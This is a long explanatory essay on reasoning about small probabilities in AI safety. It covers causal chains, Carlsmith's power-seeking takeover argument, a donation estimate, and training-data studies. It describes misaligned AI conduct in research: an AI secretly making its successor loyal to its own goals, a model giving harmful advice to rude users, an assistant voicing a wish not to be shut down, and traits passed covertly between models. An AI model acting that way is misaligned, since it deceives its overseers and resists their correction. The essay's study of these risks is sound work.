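*Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, a short post by the AI researcher Joshua Achiam on his blog Just Josh, describes the same contrast on a much larger scale. On the first view, AI's impact resembles a chaotic system, and the long-term future is highly sensitive to small things people do within a narrow window of time. On the second, it resembles statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a gas from averages over its molecules. Many AI systems will arrive gradually, abrupt events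 will average out, and a person's best efforts will be little more than noise around an average path.

Achiam leans about 10% towards the first view and 90% towards the second. He still thinks people could easily make decisions about AI that cause great harm or prevent much of the good the future might hold, so he doesn't conclude that they can relax.

Someone defending small acts could cite the 10%. If the first view were true, the stakes would be so large that even a 10% chance of it might dominate her calculation. But Achiam's version of the view combines two claims: that small acts now decide everything, and that people might "get it right". Chaos supports only the claim about small acts. If the future is like pinball, her act has a large *s* but a *q* of one half, so its expected value is zero, and a 10% chance of that future adds nothing to her calculation. She needs a future more like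 the railway, in which a small movement has a large effect that someone can foresee.

The second view leaves more room for deliberate action than it seems to. AI Impacts points out that nobody can forecast the weather more than about ten days ahead, but that historical records still allow predictions about averages. Achiam's second view similarly includes the possibility that a large enough trend among scientists towards safety would probably make things go well. Each of the many acts that make up such a trend may add a small, predictable amount to it, as a vote does. But averages are not always predictable. In discussing the human brain, AI Impacts cautions that the whole range of likely behaviour may itself shift chaotically.

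### The argument that unforeseeable effects cancel

Every act also has effects that nobody planned. A driver who stops to let someone cross delays the cars behind her, and the delay may change when a couple conceives and therefore which child they have. That child's acts will alter other lives, and so on indefinitely. The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that if an act is right because of its total consequences, and almost all of those consequences are invisible, then people have hardly any idea which of their acts are right.

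Hilary Greaves, who co-wrote *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the driver has no evidence about whether the delay or driving straight on is more likely to lead to the birth of a tyrant. The driver should therefore give the two possibilities equal probability. In the formula, P(*o* | *a*) − P(*o* | *b*) is then zero for every such outcome, and only the foreseeable effects remain, such as the pedestrian's convenience. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, to distinguish it from complex cluelessness, in which a person has real but conflicting reasons to expect different long-run effects.

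The effects cancel only in expectation. One of the two acts may actually lead to a far worse world than the other, and the driver will never find out which. The argument shows that she can choose sensibly without knowing.

Balfour attacks the argument with an example about buying groceries. The mugger asks Pascal to imagine two shops, one of them on a road near an important diplomatic building. Driving there slightly raises the chance that Pascal will crash into an envoy who is about to complete a treaty that makes nuclear war less likely, so the mugger concludes that Pascal must use the other shop. Pascal replies that he could invent an equally good story in favour of the first shop, and the mugger invites him to try. Pascal says that the first shop's branding is a calming light blue, while the other's is a fierce orange. His money would help keep the blue shop open, so some future leader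 might shop there, stay calm and refrain from a rash decision that would have endangered the world.

The mugger is impressed but gives no ground. Two stories can both be possible, he answers, without being equally plausible.

### When an unequal probability gives a reason

The mugger is probably right that the two chances of disaster are not exactly equal. To get from there to a choice of shop, however, Pascal must also be able to tell which is higher. Suppose one shop carries an extra risk of one in a trillion, and he has no idea which. He should then treat the difference as equally likely to go either way:

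½ × 10⁻¹² − ½ × 10⁻¹² = 0

He can be certain that the probabilities differ and still have no reason to prefer either shop.

A cleverer mugger would say that Pascal is not wholly ignorant. Envoys do travel near diplomatic buildings, drivers do crash, and colours may affect people's moods. Once Pascal weighs these facts, his estimate will rarely be exactly even. If he puts the probability that the orange shop is the safer choice at 50.01%, the expected reduction in risk is 0.0002 × 10⁻¹². With ten quadrillion lives at stake, driving to the orange shop then saves two lives in expectation, so a strict maximiser who trusts the estimate has to go.

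The weak point is the 50.01%. Pascal thought about envoys because the mugger mentioned them, and about paint colours because he needed an answer. A third story could push the figure below 50%, and a fourth could push it back. An estimate that reverses whenever somebody adds a story depends on what came up in conversation and is no evidence about the roads. Accident statistics for the two roads would be evidence, because they could have favoured either one before he looked, whereas a story invented to order will always favour the side its inventor wants.

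This answers the mugger's claim that every act comes with a reason based on a tiny chance of affecting vast stakes, but it doesn't defeat every mugging. If good evidence showed that an act made an outcome with such stakes slightly more likely, the stakes would still multiply that small difference, and Pascal would have to decide how much it should count.

Very small effects are hard to detect, even by experiment. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that reliably stops when told, and adding some essays to the data raises that share by one percentage point. A developer would need roughly 20,000 runs with the essays and 20,000 without to distinguish this increase from chance. For an increase of one in a million, it would need about two trillion of each. Researchers instead give a model far more text, as Liu and colleagues did, and assume that a small amount has an effect in the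 same direction. This assumption is often reasonable, but it is an additional step in the argument and needs its own support.

For the person with a free month, writing essays could have two kinds of effect. Her essays would disturb a model's training in a direction she can't predict, as would any other text, even a soup recipe. But the idea in her essays that good AI systems stop when told also gives her a reason to expect a model to become more inclined to stop, if the essays reach it and their influence persists through later training.

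The likely direction of the test's effect is easier to predict. A developer who learns that its system carries on after an order to stop has an obvious reason to correct the fault and almost none to make it worse. She can also repeat the test later and report if the correction failed. AI Impacts observes that people can partly control even chaotic weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust their actions daily as new uncertainty builds up. Once her essays are online, she may wait years for a model that shows any effect, and until then she won't know which way to adjust.

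## Putting probabilities on the links

Once the person with a free month has written out a chain, she can give each link a probability and multiply. For a chain with links L₁, L₂ and so on up to Lₙ, the product rule is

P(every link holds) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₁, L₂) × … × P(Lₙ | L₁, …, Lₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given that". Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that a link holds if all the earlier links have held. For the test option, she needs the probability that engineers at an AI company will change the system once somebody with authority has read her report, reproduced the fault and accepted the finding. That is much higher than the overall rate at which such engineers change a system because of an outsider. With conditional probabilities the rule is exact for any chain, so a wrong answer means that she has put in a wrong number or left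 something out.

The product of the links' probabilities shrinks fast as a chain lengthens. Ten links with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.35, so even a chain of very likely links fails more often than it holds. Ten links at 0.5 each give about one in a thousand, and ten at 0.1 each give one in ten billion.

Dividing a link into smaller steps can also easily lower the product without any new evidence. Suppose she gives one link a probability of 0.5 and then divides it into three steps. The probabilities of the steps should still multiply to 0.5, which requires about 0.79 for each. If she gives each step 0.5 because she feels unsure about it, the link's probability falls to 0.125.

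### How small disagreements grow

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) work through a toy example about whether some AI systems might soon matter morally for their own sake. It has three steps, all of which must hold: sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad) is enough to make a being matter morally, certain computations are enough for sentience, and some AI system will soon be capable of those computations.

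Someone who gives each step 25% gets 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, which Long and colleagues round to 2%. They think 90%, 50% and 50% would be reasonable, which gives 22.5%. The two sets of estimates differ by a factor of 3.6 on the first step and a factor of two on each of the others, yet the results differ by a factor of more than 14. Long and colleagues say that both calculations assume the steps are independent. They would take precautions in either case, since they consider even a 2% chance too large to ignore.

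Errors within one person's estimate grow in the same way. Suppose she might be wrong by a factor of three, in either direction, on each of four links. If all four errors point the same way, her product is wrong by a factor of 81. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so she would typically be wrong by a factor nearer nine. A single figure such as "one in 40,000" doesn't show this uncertainty, so she should give a range.

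Changing the probability of one link changes the product by the same ratio. Raising a link from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the product by 1.8, while raising one from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies it by ten. She therefore gains little by refining her estimate of the chance that web crawlers will find her essays. She should spend her time on the chance that a model learns anything lasting from them, because her estimate of that could be wrong by several powers of ten.

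### Links that hold or fail together

Suppose she has found a fault and reported it. A manager must then read the report, an engineer must reproduce the fault, someone must prioritize it, the team must fix it, and the company must keep the fix in its next version. She doesn't know whether this company takes outside testers seriously. Each of these five links has a probability of 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. She considers the two cases equally likely.

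The average probability of each link is 0.5, and 0.5⁵ is about 0.03. But that calculation treats each link as a fresh toss of a coin, when a single fact about the company governs all five. She should calculate the two cases separately and then average the results:

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

The right answer is almost ten times the careless one. The product rule also gives the right answer if she updates each probability on the earlier links having held. The chance that a manager reads the report is 0.5. If one does, she is probably dealing with the serious kind of company, so the chance that an engineer reproduces the fault rises to 0.82. The next link has a chance of 0.89, and the last two have about 0.90 each. The product of all five is again 0.30.

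She could also email the company before she starts to ask whether it takes testers seriously, and she might learn more from the reply than from a week spent adjusting the five numbers. Her estimate would rise to 0.59 if she learned that it does, and fall to one in 100,000 if she learned that it doesn't.

Dependence can also make a chain weaker than it looks, because success at one link can lower the probability of the next. An essay about well-behaved AI is more likely to spread, and so to enter training data, when the subject is already popular. But the data will then contain plenty of similar writing by other people, so the essay will add less to it.

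### Fermi's ten per cent

People who distrust long causal chains can be as careless with probabilities as people who favour them. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (Yudkowsky, 2013) retells a story from the early days of nuclear physics. Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. Their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he thought, and Fermi said "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he conceded a "remote possibility", which he put at ten per cent. Rabi objected that nobody would call a ten per cent chance remote if their own life depended on it.

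Yudkowsky thinks that Fermi's mistake was giving too low a probability, not failing to multiply a small probability by large stakes. As far as Yudkowsky knows, nothing in physics made a chain reaction improbable, and existing knowledge gave reason to expect one. Nobody had demonstrated one, but this was weak evidence against it, because nobody was likely to have done so by then even if it was possible. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi made up a figure to sound like a solemn doubter, and that he would have said "one in ten thousand" if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. Yudkowsky admits that this may be unkind to a famously good estimator.

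Chain reactions proved possible, but this doesn't show that the ten per cent estimate was wrong, because events with a ten per cent chance happen one time in ten. Yudkowsky's case depends on the physics, and he credits Szilard and Rabi with seeing the logic in advance. His reasoning about the missing demonstration also applies to the essay option. Perhaps nobody has shown that a newcomer's essays changed a model's behaviour, but the effect would be so hard to detect that she can conclude little from this. Unlike Szilard, though, she has no established theory that predicts the effect.

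Yudkowsky also complains that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing the steps that must all go right and none of the alternatives. He later named this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. The six equal chances look suspicious because surviving three stages would have shown that Trump was stronger than Silver supposed, so his chance at the fourth should have been better than even. But his victory alone doesn't refute a 2% forecast, just as the chain reaction doesn't refute Fermi.

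One reply is that some events really do need many things to go right, and naming a fallacy doesn't make them more probable. Anyone who thinks a product too low should be able to point to the link with the wrong number or to the path that is missing. Another reply is to keep the steps but handle them more carefully. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this in an argument with six premises, each conditional on those before it:

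1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have powerful abilities, make plans and understand what power over people would bring them.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage.
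5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a rough probability and multiplied them to reach about 5%, which he called "highly-unstable". He included an appendix on the problems of arguments with many steps, and in May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Both figures are one person's judgements at the time, but the revision shows how sensitive such products are. The six premises must average about 61% each (as a geometric mean) to give 5% and about 68% to give 10%, so raising that average by seven percentage points doubles the risk.

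### Missing links and missing paths

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing a dead body in the hope that someone can revive it later. He gave a probability of more than 95% that preserving the brain preserves the mind, 80% that freezing keeps the necessary information, 30% that a future society could recover it, and 20% that his provider would keep him frozen until someone chose to revive him. Each figure was conditional on the earlier ones, and their product was about 5%.

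Another reader noticed that he had left out a link, which was that he would also have to die in a way that left his brain fit to preserve. The probability of this could be estimated from public statistics on causes of death for people of his age and country. A participant who had done this for himself put sudden or destructive deaths at more than half of all deaths in his own age group, and at about 15% between the ages of 45 and 54. With those figures, the original 5% falls below 2.5% for someone in the participant's age group and to about 4% for someone aged 45 to 54.

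Leaving out a path has the opposite effect. If an act can reach its end by two independent paths with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

Suppose her test has a 10% chance of leading to a correction because the developer's staff read it, and a 5% chance because one of the developer's customers reads it and complains. The chance of a correction by either route is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. Long and colleagues similarly note that sentience may not be the only thing that makes a being matter, so the total chance may exceed 22.5%.

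But she can count only the paths that begin with her own act. If the developer has a 60% chance of correcting the fault without her, her test changes the outcome only in the remaining 40% of cases, so her chance of making a difference is about 6% (0.145 × 0.40). This assumes that her chance of success is the same whether or not the developer would have corrected the fault without her. If the developer tends to miss the same faults that it would refuse to correct, the true figure is lower. Additional ways of reaching a good result without her make that result more likely, but they reduce how much her test adds to its probability.

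### When every link sounds likely

Someone who is fond of a chain tends to make the opposite mistake and overestimate its probability. Suppose a crawler copies her essays, a new model learns from them that a good AI system stops when told, and years later a tired nurse orders a hospital's system to stop and it does, just before it would have given a patient the wrong drug. Every detail makes the next one easier to picture. But the system is at least as likely to stop for any reason as it is to stop *because of her essays*, since the first case includes the second. The conjunction fallacy is judging a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts.

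Experts make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the year ahead. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and a second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability on average, although an invasion was only one of many possible reasons for a break. The invasion gave them a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

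Writing a probability beside each link guards against this, because she has to look at the product. It doesn't help if her story has led her to inflate every number. A person who finds ten links "very likely", at 0.9 each, can get 0.35 for something that almost never happens. She also needs an estimate that doesn't depend on her story, which she can get by asking how much an average effort of the same size achieves.

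### One vote and a billion dollars

Many outcomes don't move by small amounts. A candidate wins or loses, and one more vote nearly always changes nothing. In an election with *n* voters, the chance that a single vote decides the result is roughly

*k* / *n*

where *k* lies between 1 and 10 and is higher when people expect a close race. To see where this comes from, suppose a forecaster thinks one candidate could finish anywhere from five percentage points behind to five ahead. That range is a tenth of the electorate wide, so it contains about *n*/10 possible margins. If all are equally likely, the one margin that a single vote would overturn has a probability of about 10/*n*. If the result could fall anywhere in a range as wide as the whole electorate, the probability is about 1/*n*. With ten million voters, one vote therefore has between one chance in ten million and one in a million of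 deciding the election.

The same reasoning applies to other thresholds. Suppose a developer opens an investigation after every fiftieth complaint about a fault, and a user who complains doesn't know how many complaints have arrived since the last investigation. Her complaint then has one chance in fifty of triggering an investigation, so its expected effect is a fiftieth of an investigation. This works only if the count might be close to the threshold. When everybody knows a candidate is thirty points behind, *k* is far below 1. A developer that has ignored five hundred complaints may have no threshold.

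A similar calculation can turn a large effort into an average share for each contributor. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, uses a figure for spending on AI safety in an argument about whether people may ignore very small probabilities. She suggests that one billion dollars would lower the risk of human extinction by at least one in 100,000. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the two assumptions behind it. AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next hundred years, and the money removes 1% of that risk:

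0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

A thousand dollars is a millionth of a billion. If returns are constant, meaning that every thousand dollars has the same effect, a gift of that size lowers the risk by one in 100 billion.

Kosonen intends the estimate to be cautious. The same summary gives 5% as the median expert estimate of extinction from AI, and if we use that instead of 0.1%, the thousand dollars would lower the risk by one in two billion. Both results rest on a guess that a billion dollars would remove 1% of the risk. Greaves and colleagues assumed the same reduction for their £1 billion of grants, so the agreement between the two is not evidence for either. Returns on spending are also rarely constant. On the estimates Kosonen uses for asteroids, NASA's past sky survey reduced extinction risk by more than a thousand times as much per dollar as a further search would.

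The figure can still help show when the product of the probabilities is too high. Suppose the person's essay chain gives a one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction. At Kosonen's rate, her free month would be worth $100 million of ordinary spending on AI safety. With the 5% risk, it would still be worth $2 million. Some months of work have been worth that much, but she would need to explain why hers is likely to be one of them. If she can't, she has probably put too high a number on at least one link.

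### A published chain from a donation to safer AI

On 20 October 2025 Eric Neyman published a calculation of this kind in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*. He put a number on nearly every link in his chain, which few people do in published work. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill that would require developers of the largest AI models to follow safety plans and report dangerous incidents. He announced that day that he was running for the United States House of Representatives, and Neyman urged readers to donate to his campaign.

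The district is so strongly Democratic that whoever won the party's primary was almost certain to win the seat. Neyman gave Bores about a 20% chance and estimated what it would cost to raise that by one percentage point:

| Step | Neyman's estimate | Cost of one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising wins an extra vote | $300 a vote | |
| Bores loses by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% chance | about $190,000 |
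| Money on the first day also attracts endorsements | worth 2.5 times as much | about $75,000 |
| Opponents spend more in response | 10% less effective | about $85,000 |

The 1.6% serves the same purpose as the *k*/*n* formula. Dividing it by 1,000 votes gives each vote about one chance in 62,500 of changing the result. Neyman expected around 90,000 voters, so his *k* was about 1.4. This is near the bottom of the usual range, which suits a race that nobody could yet predict.

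He then estimated what the election of Bores would do to existential risk. He thought that wise rather than unwise decisions about AI by the US government would change the risk by 5%. He attributed about 10% of the government's influence to Congress, and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might later do as much good in another office, such as a cabinet post:

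0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000

The doubling is an example of counting other paths. Neyman gave Bores, if elected, a 4% chance of later becoming a senator, 4% of joining the cabinet, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president.

When the two halves are combined, $85,000 on the first day would lower existential risk by 0.01 × 0.0002, or one in 500,000. For $1,000 that is about one in 42 million, more than two thousand times the reduction that Kosonen's rate implies. Part of the gap comes from Kosonen's deliberately low estimate of the risk, and Neyman thought he had found an exceptional opportunity. But the one in 5,000 is the product of four rough guesses, and if each was too high by a factor of three, the true figure would be about one in 400,000.

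The following month, Michael Dickens checked the calculation in *Epistemic spot check* (2025). He thought the structure was reasonable but replaced most of the single figures with ranges. The middle 50% of his estimates for the cost of one percentage point ran from $36,000 to $380,000, a factor of about eleven, compared with about four for Neyman's range. Most of the uncertainty came from the cost of a vote. In a quick search, he found one study that put it at $145 in elections of the 1990s and another whose results implied an implausibly low cost. Dickens considered the multiplier for early money and the discount for opponents' spending "completely made up".

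He left the step from an election to a lower risk of extinction for another day, calling it much harder to estimate, though it contains the largest guesses in the chain. The scrutiny went to the half that can be checked against voting records, as tends to happen with chains like this.

The primary took place on 23 June 2026. According to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026), Lasher, another member of the Assembly, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second with 35%. If about 90,000 people voted, as Neyman had expected, Bores lost by roughly 3,600 votes. That is well outside the 1,000-vote margin in the calculation, so probably no single donor giving the legal maximum of $7,000 could have changed the result.

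A candidate with a 20% chance of winning loses four times out of five, so the defeat is weak evidence against Neyman's estimate. The details are better evidence about his inputs. He had guessed that Bores would get 25% of the vote and Lasher 35%, which underestimated Bores by ten points. He had also expected Bores to talk little about AI because few voters cared about it. That changed in November, as he wrote two months before the vote in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026).

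He also underestimated the spending. He had allowed for perhaps $2 million of extra spending by a super PAC (a committee that can spend without limit but can't coordinate with a candidate) if strong fundraising by Bores drew it into the race. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* puts total super PAC spending at $27 million. With so much spent on the same voters, an extra vote probably costs far more than $300. Yet Jewish Insider also reports that spending by AI-linked groups helped make Bores better known as an advocate of regulation, which Neyman's 10% discount did not account for. The vote could not test the one-in-5,000 figure because Bores never took the seat.

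## Checking whether an effect reaches trained models and lasts

Researchers can test parts of the essay chain in a laboratory, whereas they can't rerun an election. The essay chain depends mainly on two links: text that strangers publish must change how a model behaves, and that change must persist through the rest of the model's training and into its successors.

### Four models with different reading

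Essays such as *the void* used to be the main support for the idea that a model might come to behave the way people describe AI behaving. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the first controlled study of this idea.

The researchers compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. Every model learned to predict text from 500 billion tokens of general web pages, and then from another 50 billion of higher quality. (A token is a piece of a word, on average about three-quarters of one.) The models differed in their training text about AI. One was trained on the web text unchanged. For another, the researchers replaced most of the writing about AI with other pages. The remaining two were trained on the unchanged text plus synthetic documents, which other AI systems had written to order and which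 made up about 1% of the total. For one of these two models, the documents described AI systems that behaved badly, and for the other, AI systems that behaved well.

The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction. Each described an AI that could gain some advantage by misbehaving, what it chose, and why it avoided the alternative.

To test the models, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions with the help of an AI system. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it goes against what people intend for the AI. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated documents about similar situations, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. They generated none for the other 1,503,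 to see whether the effect carried over to new situations.

The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any of the models had learned to act as an assistant.

| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
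| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on ordinary text scored little better than the 50% expected from random answers. Documents about well-behaved AI produced a clear preference for the aligned action, even in situations that none of the documents were written to match. Documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the others. Removing text about AI from the training data helped, but much less than adding documents about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on very little text about AI in high-stakes situations hasn't learned what is wrong with the tempting choice.

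Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so the researchers did only one run per condition. The fall from 45% to 9% is much too large to come from the random seed, but the rise from 45% to 51% might be chance.

### What remained after later training

A company would train such a model to be an assistant before releasing it, and that might erase whatever the model had learned from its earlier training. Tice and colleagues therefore gave all four models the same further training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

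Much of the difference remained. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. The model that had read bad examples ended up making fewer misaligned choices than the one that had read ordinary text, perhaps because seeing bad behaviour early makes it easier for later training to remove that behaviour.

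The timing of the documents mattered too. In further runs, the researchers added about 500 million tokens of good examples only at the very end of the initial training. After the later training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on ten times as many such tokens throughout. A developer can therefore get most of the effect with a tenth of the tokens by adding them at the end. People who publish on the web can't do this, because they don't control when a model is trained on their work.

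The later training in this experiment was also gentler than a leading company's, leaving out several methods that such companies now use, including training a model on a written constitution. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests, whereas the questions were about deception and the pursuit of power. Training a model directly to stop when told might overwrite the influence of the essays, or might achieve the same result without them. Tice and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the influence would persist through more extensive training.

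They also tested choices between two written options, because models of this size can't carry out long tasks. In the essay chain, that is good evidence for the third link (the model comes to expect AI systems to behave well), some evidence for the fourth (the expectation survives later training), and much weaker evidence for the fifth (the model actually stops in the middle of a job). The good examples did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

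### Stories about spreadsheets, bees and universities

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments on much larger models with much less text. The researchers fine-tuned finished assistants, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the open model Kimi-K2.6, on a few thousand very short stories about people. No AI appeared in the stories. The researchers tested whether the assistants would take on the characters' traits in ordinary conversation.

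In one experiment, researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which a character gives a colleague good advice about a spreadsheet. In one version, the narration hints that she dislikes the work, for example by describing her fingers pausing over the keys, but she never says so. Before training on any stories, the model chose a spreadsheet task over a task of comforting someone 36% of the time. After 4,000 stories in which the helper seemed to dislike spreadsheets, it did so 16% of the time, and after 4,000 in which she seemed to enjoy them, 66%. After stories with no hint either way, the figure was 43%. The preference also spread to tasks the stories never mentioned. For example, a model trained on stories about people who enjoyed spreadsheets became more willing to solve logic puzzles.

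A small proportion of the stories could be enough to change a model's behavior. In another experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helper who gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting model gave such advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. With no such stories in the set, the rate with rude users was about 1%.

The researchers also found that an assistant takes on more from characters who resemble it. They trained a model on two sets of stories at once, giving helpful characters one odd habit, such as talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters another, such as talking about crows. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. It also adopted the habits of characters linked to famous universities more than twice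 as often as those of otherwise identical characters linked to less famous ones (49.6% against 21.7%).

For someone planning to write essays, this suggests that the kind of character matters as well as how it behaves. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI systems did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about humans. A story about a patient, knowledgeable person who stops when asked might therefore influence a model about as much as one about a well-behaved robot.

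But the models learned these stories last, so the experiments do not show whether the stories' effects would survive the training that normally follows. The stories also weren't mixed into data on the scale of the whole web. Some simple habits survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat, but the tendency to copy similar characters became much weaker in a model whose mixed data resembled that of initial training.

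There is a little evidence about text that wasn't written for an experiment. *Story Imprinting* cites Grosse and colleagues (2023), who estimated which training documents had most influenced a particular answer. When an assistant said that it did not want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents described a person struggling to survive in a desert. If that estimate is right, writing that has nothing to do with AI can affect how a model talks about being switched off, and her essays would be competing with the survival stories on the web.

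### Twenty essays among trillions of tokens

Suppose the person with a free month writes twenty essays of 1,500 words each, or about 40,000 tokens in total. In their main experiment, Tice and colleagues trained a model on 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI, nearly 140,000 times as much.

A commercial model would dilute her essays further. Suppose a large developer trains its next model on 15 trillion tokens, so that 1% of the data is 150 billion. If the effect were proportional to a text's share of the data, and 1% again bought a fall of 36 percentage points, her essays would reduce misaligned choices by

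36 × 40,000 / 150,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00001 percentage points

or about one choice in ten million.

That may be too pessimistic. *Story Imprinting* cites earlier findings that some narrow behaviours depend more on how many documents contain them than on those documents' share of the data. If only the amount of text mattered, and 500 million tokens produced the whole 36-point effect, then 40,000 tokens would produce about 0.003 points, or one choice in 35,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 300. Neither study tested an amount as small as one person's output, so she can't tell which estimate is closer, or whether so little text has any consistent effect.

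The lower figure is probably more accurate for a trait like stopping when told to, because people have already written a great deal about whether machines obey an order to stop, including many stories in which the machine refuses. A narrow behaviour, by contrast, may depend on a cue that hardly any other document mentions, so little else in the data counteracts it.

Filters are another obstacle. To produce the model trained on little text about AI, Tice and colleagues used a list of terms that flagged 9.3% of the web text. Some terms targeted stories about evil machines, but others caught general discussion of AI, whatever its tone. A developer that used such a list would discard her essays too. It would have some reason to use one, since removing the flagged text reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%.

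The greatest difficulty for the essay option is that the experiments succeeded. If documents about well-behaved AI work, a developer can produce them by the million and add them to the training data when they will have the most effect. The better this works, the less a stranger's twenty essays contribute beyond what the developer would have done anyway. Tice and colleagues generated about 15 million documents, good and bad, with six AI models. A team called Hyperstition also gave them hundreds of thousands of stories about aligned AI directly, without waiting for a crawler to collect them. *Story Imprinting* reports that other researchers have trained models on stories in which an AI lives up to its developer's written ideals.

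Yet public essays did affect this research by another path. Tice and colleagues name nostalgebraist, Joe Carlsmith and two other writers, and say their paper "would not have materialised without these essays". One of their test questions began as a passage in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future, and the researchers generated thousands of documents to match each such question. In both cases, a few people with a model to train read something and acted on it. These examples were chosen after the fact because they succeeded, and the essays argued about how models learn rather than portraying well-behaved ones. Still, they suggest that her writing is more likely to matter if she aims it at a person who trains models than at the training data.

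### From one generation of models to the next

Suppose that her essays do change a model. The company will replace that model, and its successor may keep the change or lose it. Let *r* be the probability that a change survives from one generation to the next, given that it has lasted so far. If *r* is the same each time, the chance that the change lasts for *n* generations is

*r*ⁿ

A modest change in *r*, the chance that each generation preserves a trait, greatly changes the chance that the trait lasts ten generations. That chance is about 0.001 when *r* = 0.5, about 0.35 when *r* = 0.9, and about 0.90 when *r* = 0.99.

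New models replace old ones quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. These changes don't always mark a new generation, since the lead may pass to another company or to a revised version of an existing model. A revised version is likely to keep most of the old one's traits. Even so, a model that learned from her essays might not stay in use for long.

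Nobody has measured *r* for a trait such as stopping when told, but it depends on whether later models also learn from her essays. If the essays stay online, the next model can learn the trait from them directly, without inheriting it from an earlier model, which favours the essay option. However, the essays would make up a shrinking share of a growing web, and each new set of filters could exclude them.

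A model can also pass on its traits through its writing, since people post its answers and later models may be trained on them. *Story Imprinting* provides evidence that visible content from one family of models can affect another. Kimi-K2 wrote the stories about insulted helpers, and they changed GPT-4.1, which a different company built.

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that one model can pass a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait. In one example, they gave a model a liking for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to like owls too. The trait generally did not pass when the two models had different bases, meaning the initially trained networks they started from. Hidden signals could therefore carry a trait between versions of a model built on the same base, but they are much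 less likely to carry it into a new generation that a company trains from scratch.

People also preserve traits. MacAskill and Davidson point out that a company's employees may resist changing what they have done before. This matters for the test option because, if the developer adds her test to the checks that every new model must pass, each generation gets a fresh correction. *r* then becomes the chance that the developer keeps using the test and acting on the results. She can ask the developer about this and offer to write the test so that it is easy to rerun. Without such an arrangement, a correction to one model may not carry over to the next.

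### Tarsney's model of events that cancel an effect

Some of the largest estimates of value require an effect to last for thousands or millions of years. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, worked out how long it would have to last to justify them. (Longtermism is the view that what people should do now depends mainly on effects in the far future.)

Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into a better state in the hope that it stays there. Such an attempt stops making a difference once the good state ends, or once the world would have reached that state without help. Suppose the essays cause a company's models to stop when told. The effect ends next year if a new model no longer does this. It also ends next year if the company would have corrected the fault by then anyway, even though its models still stop when told.

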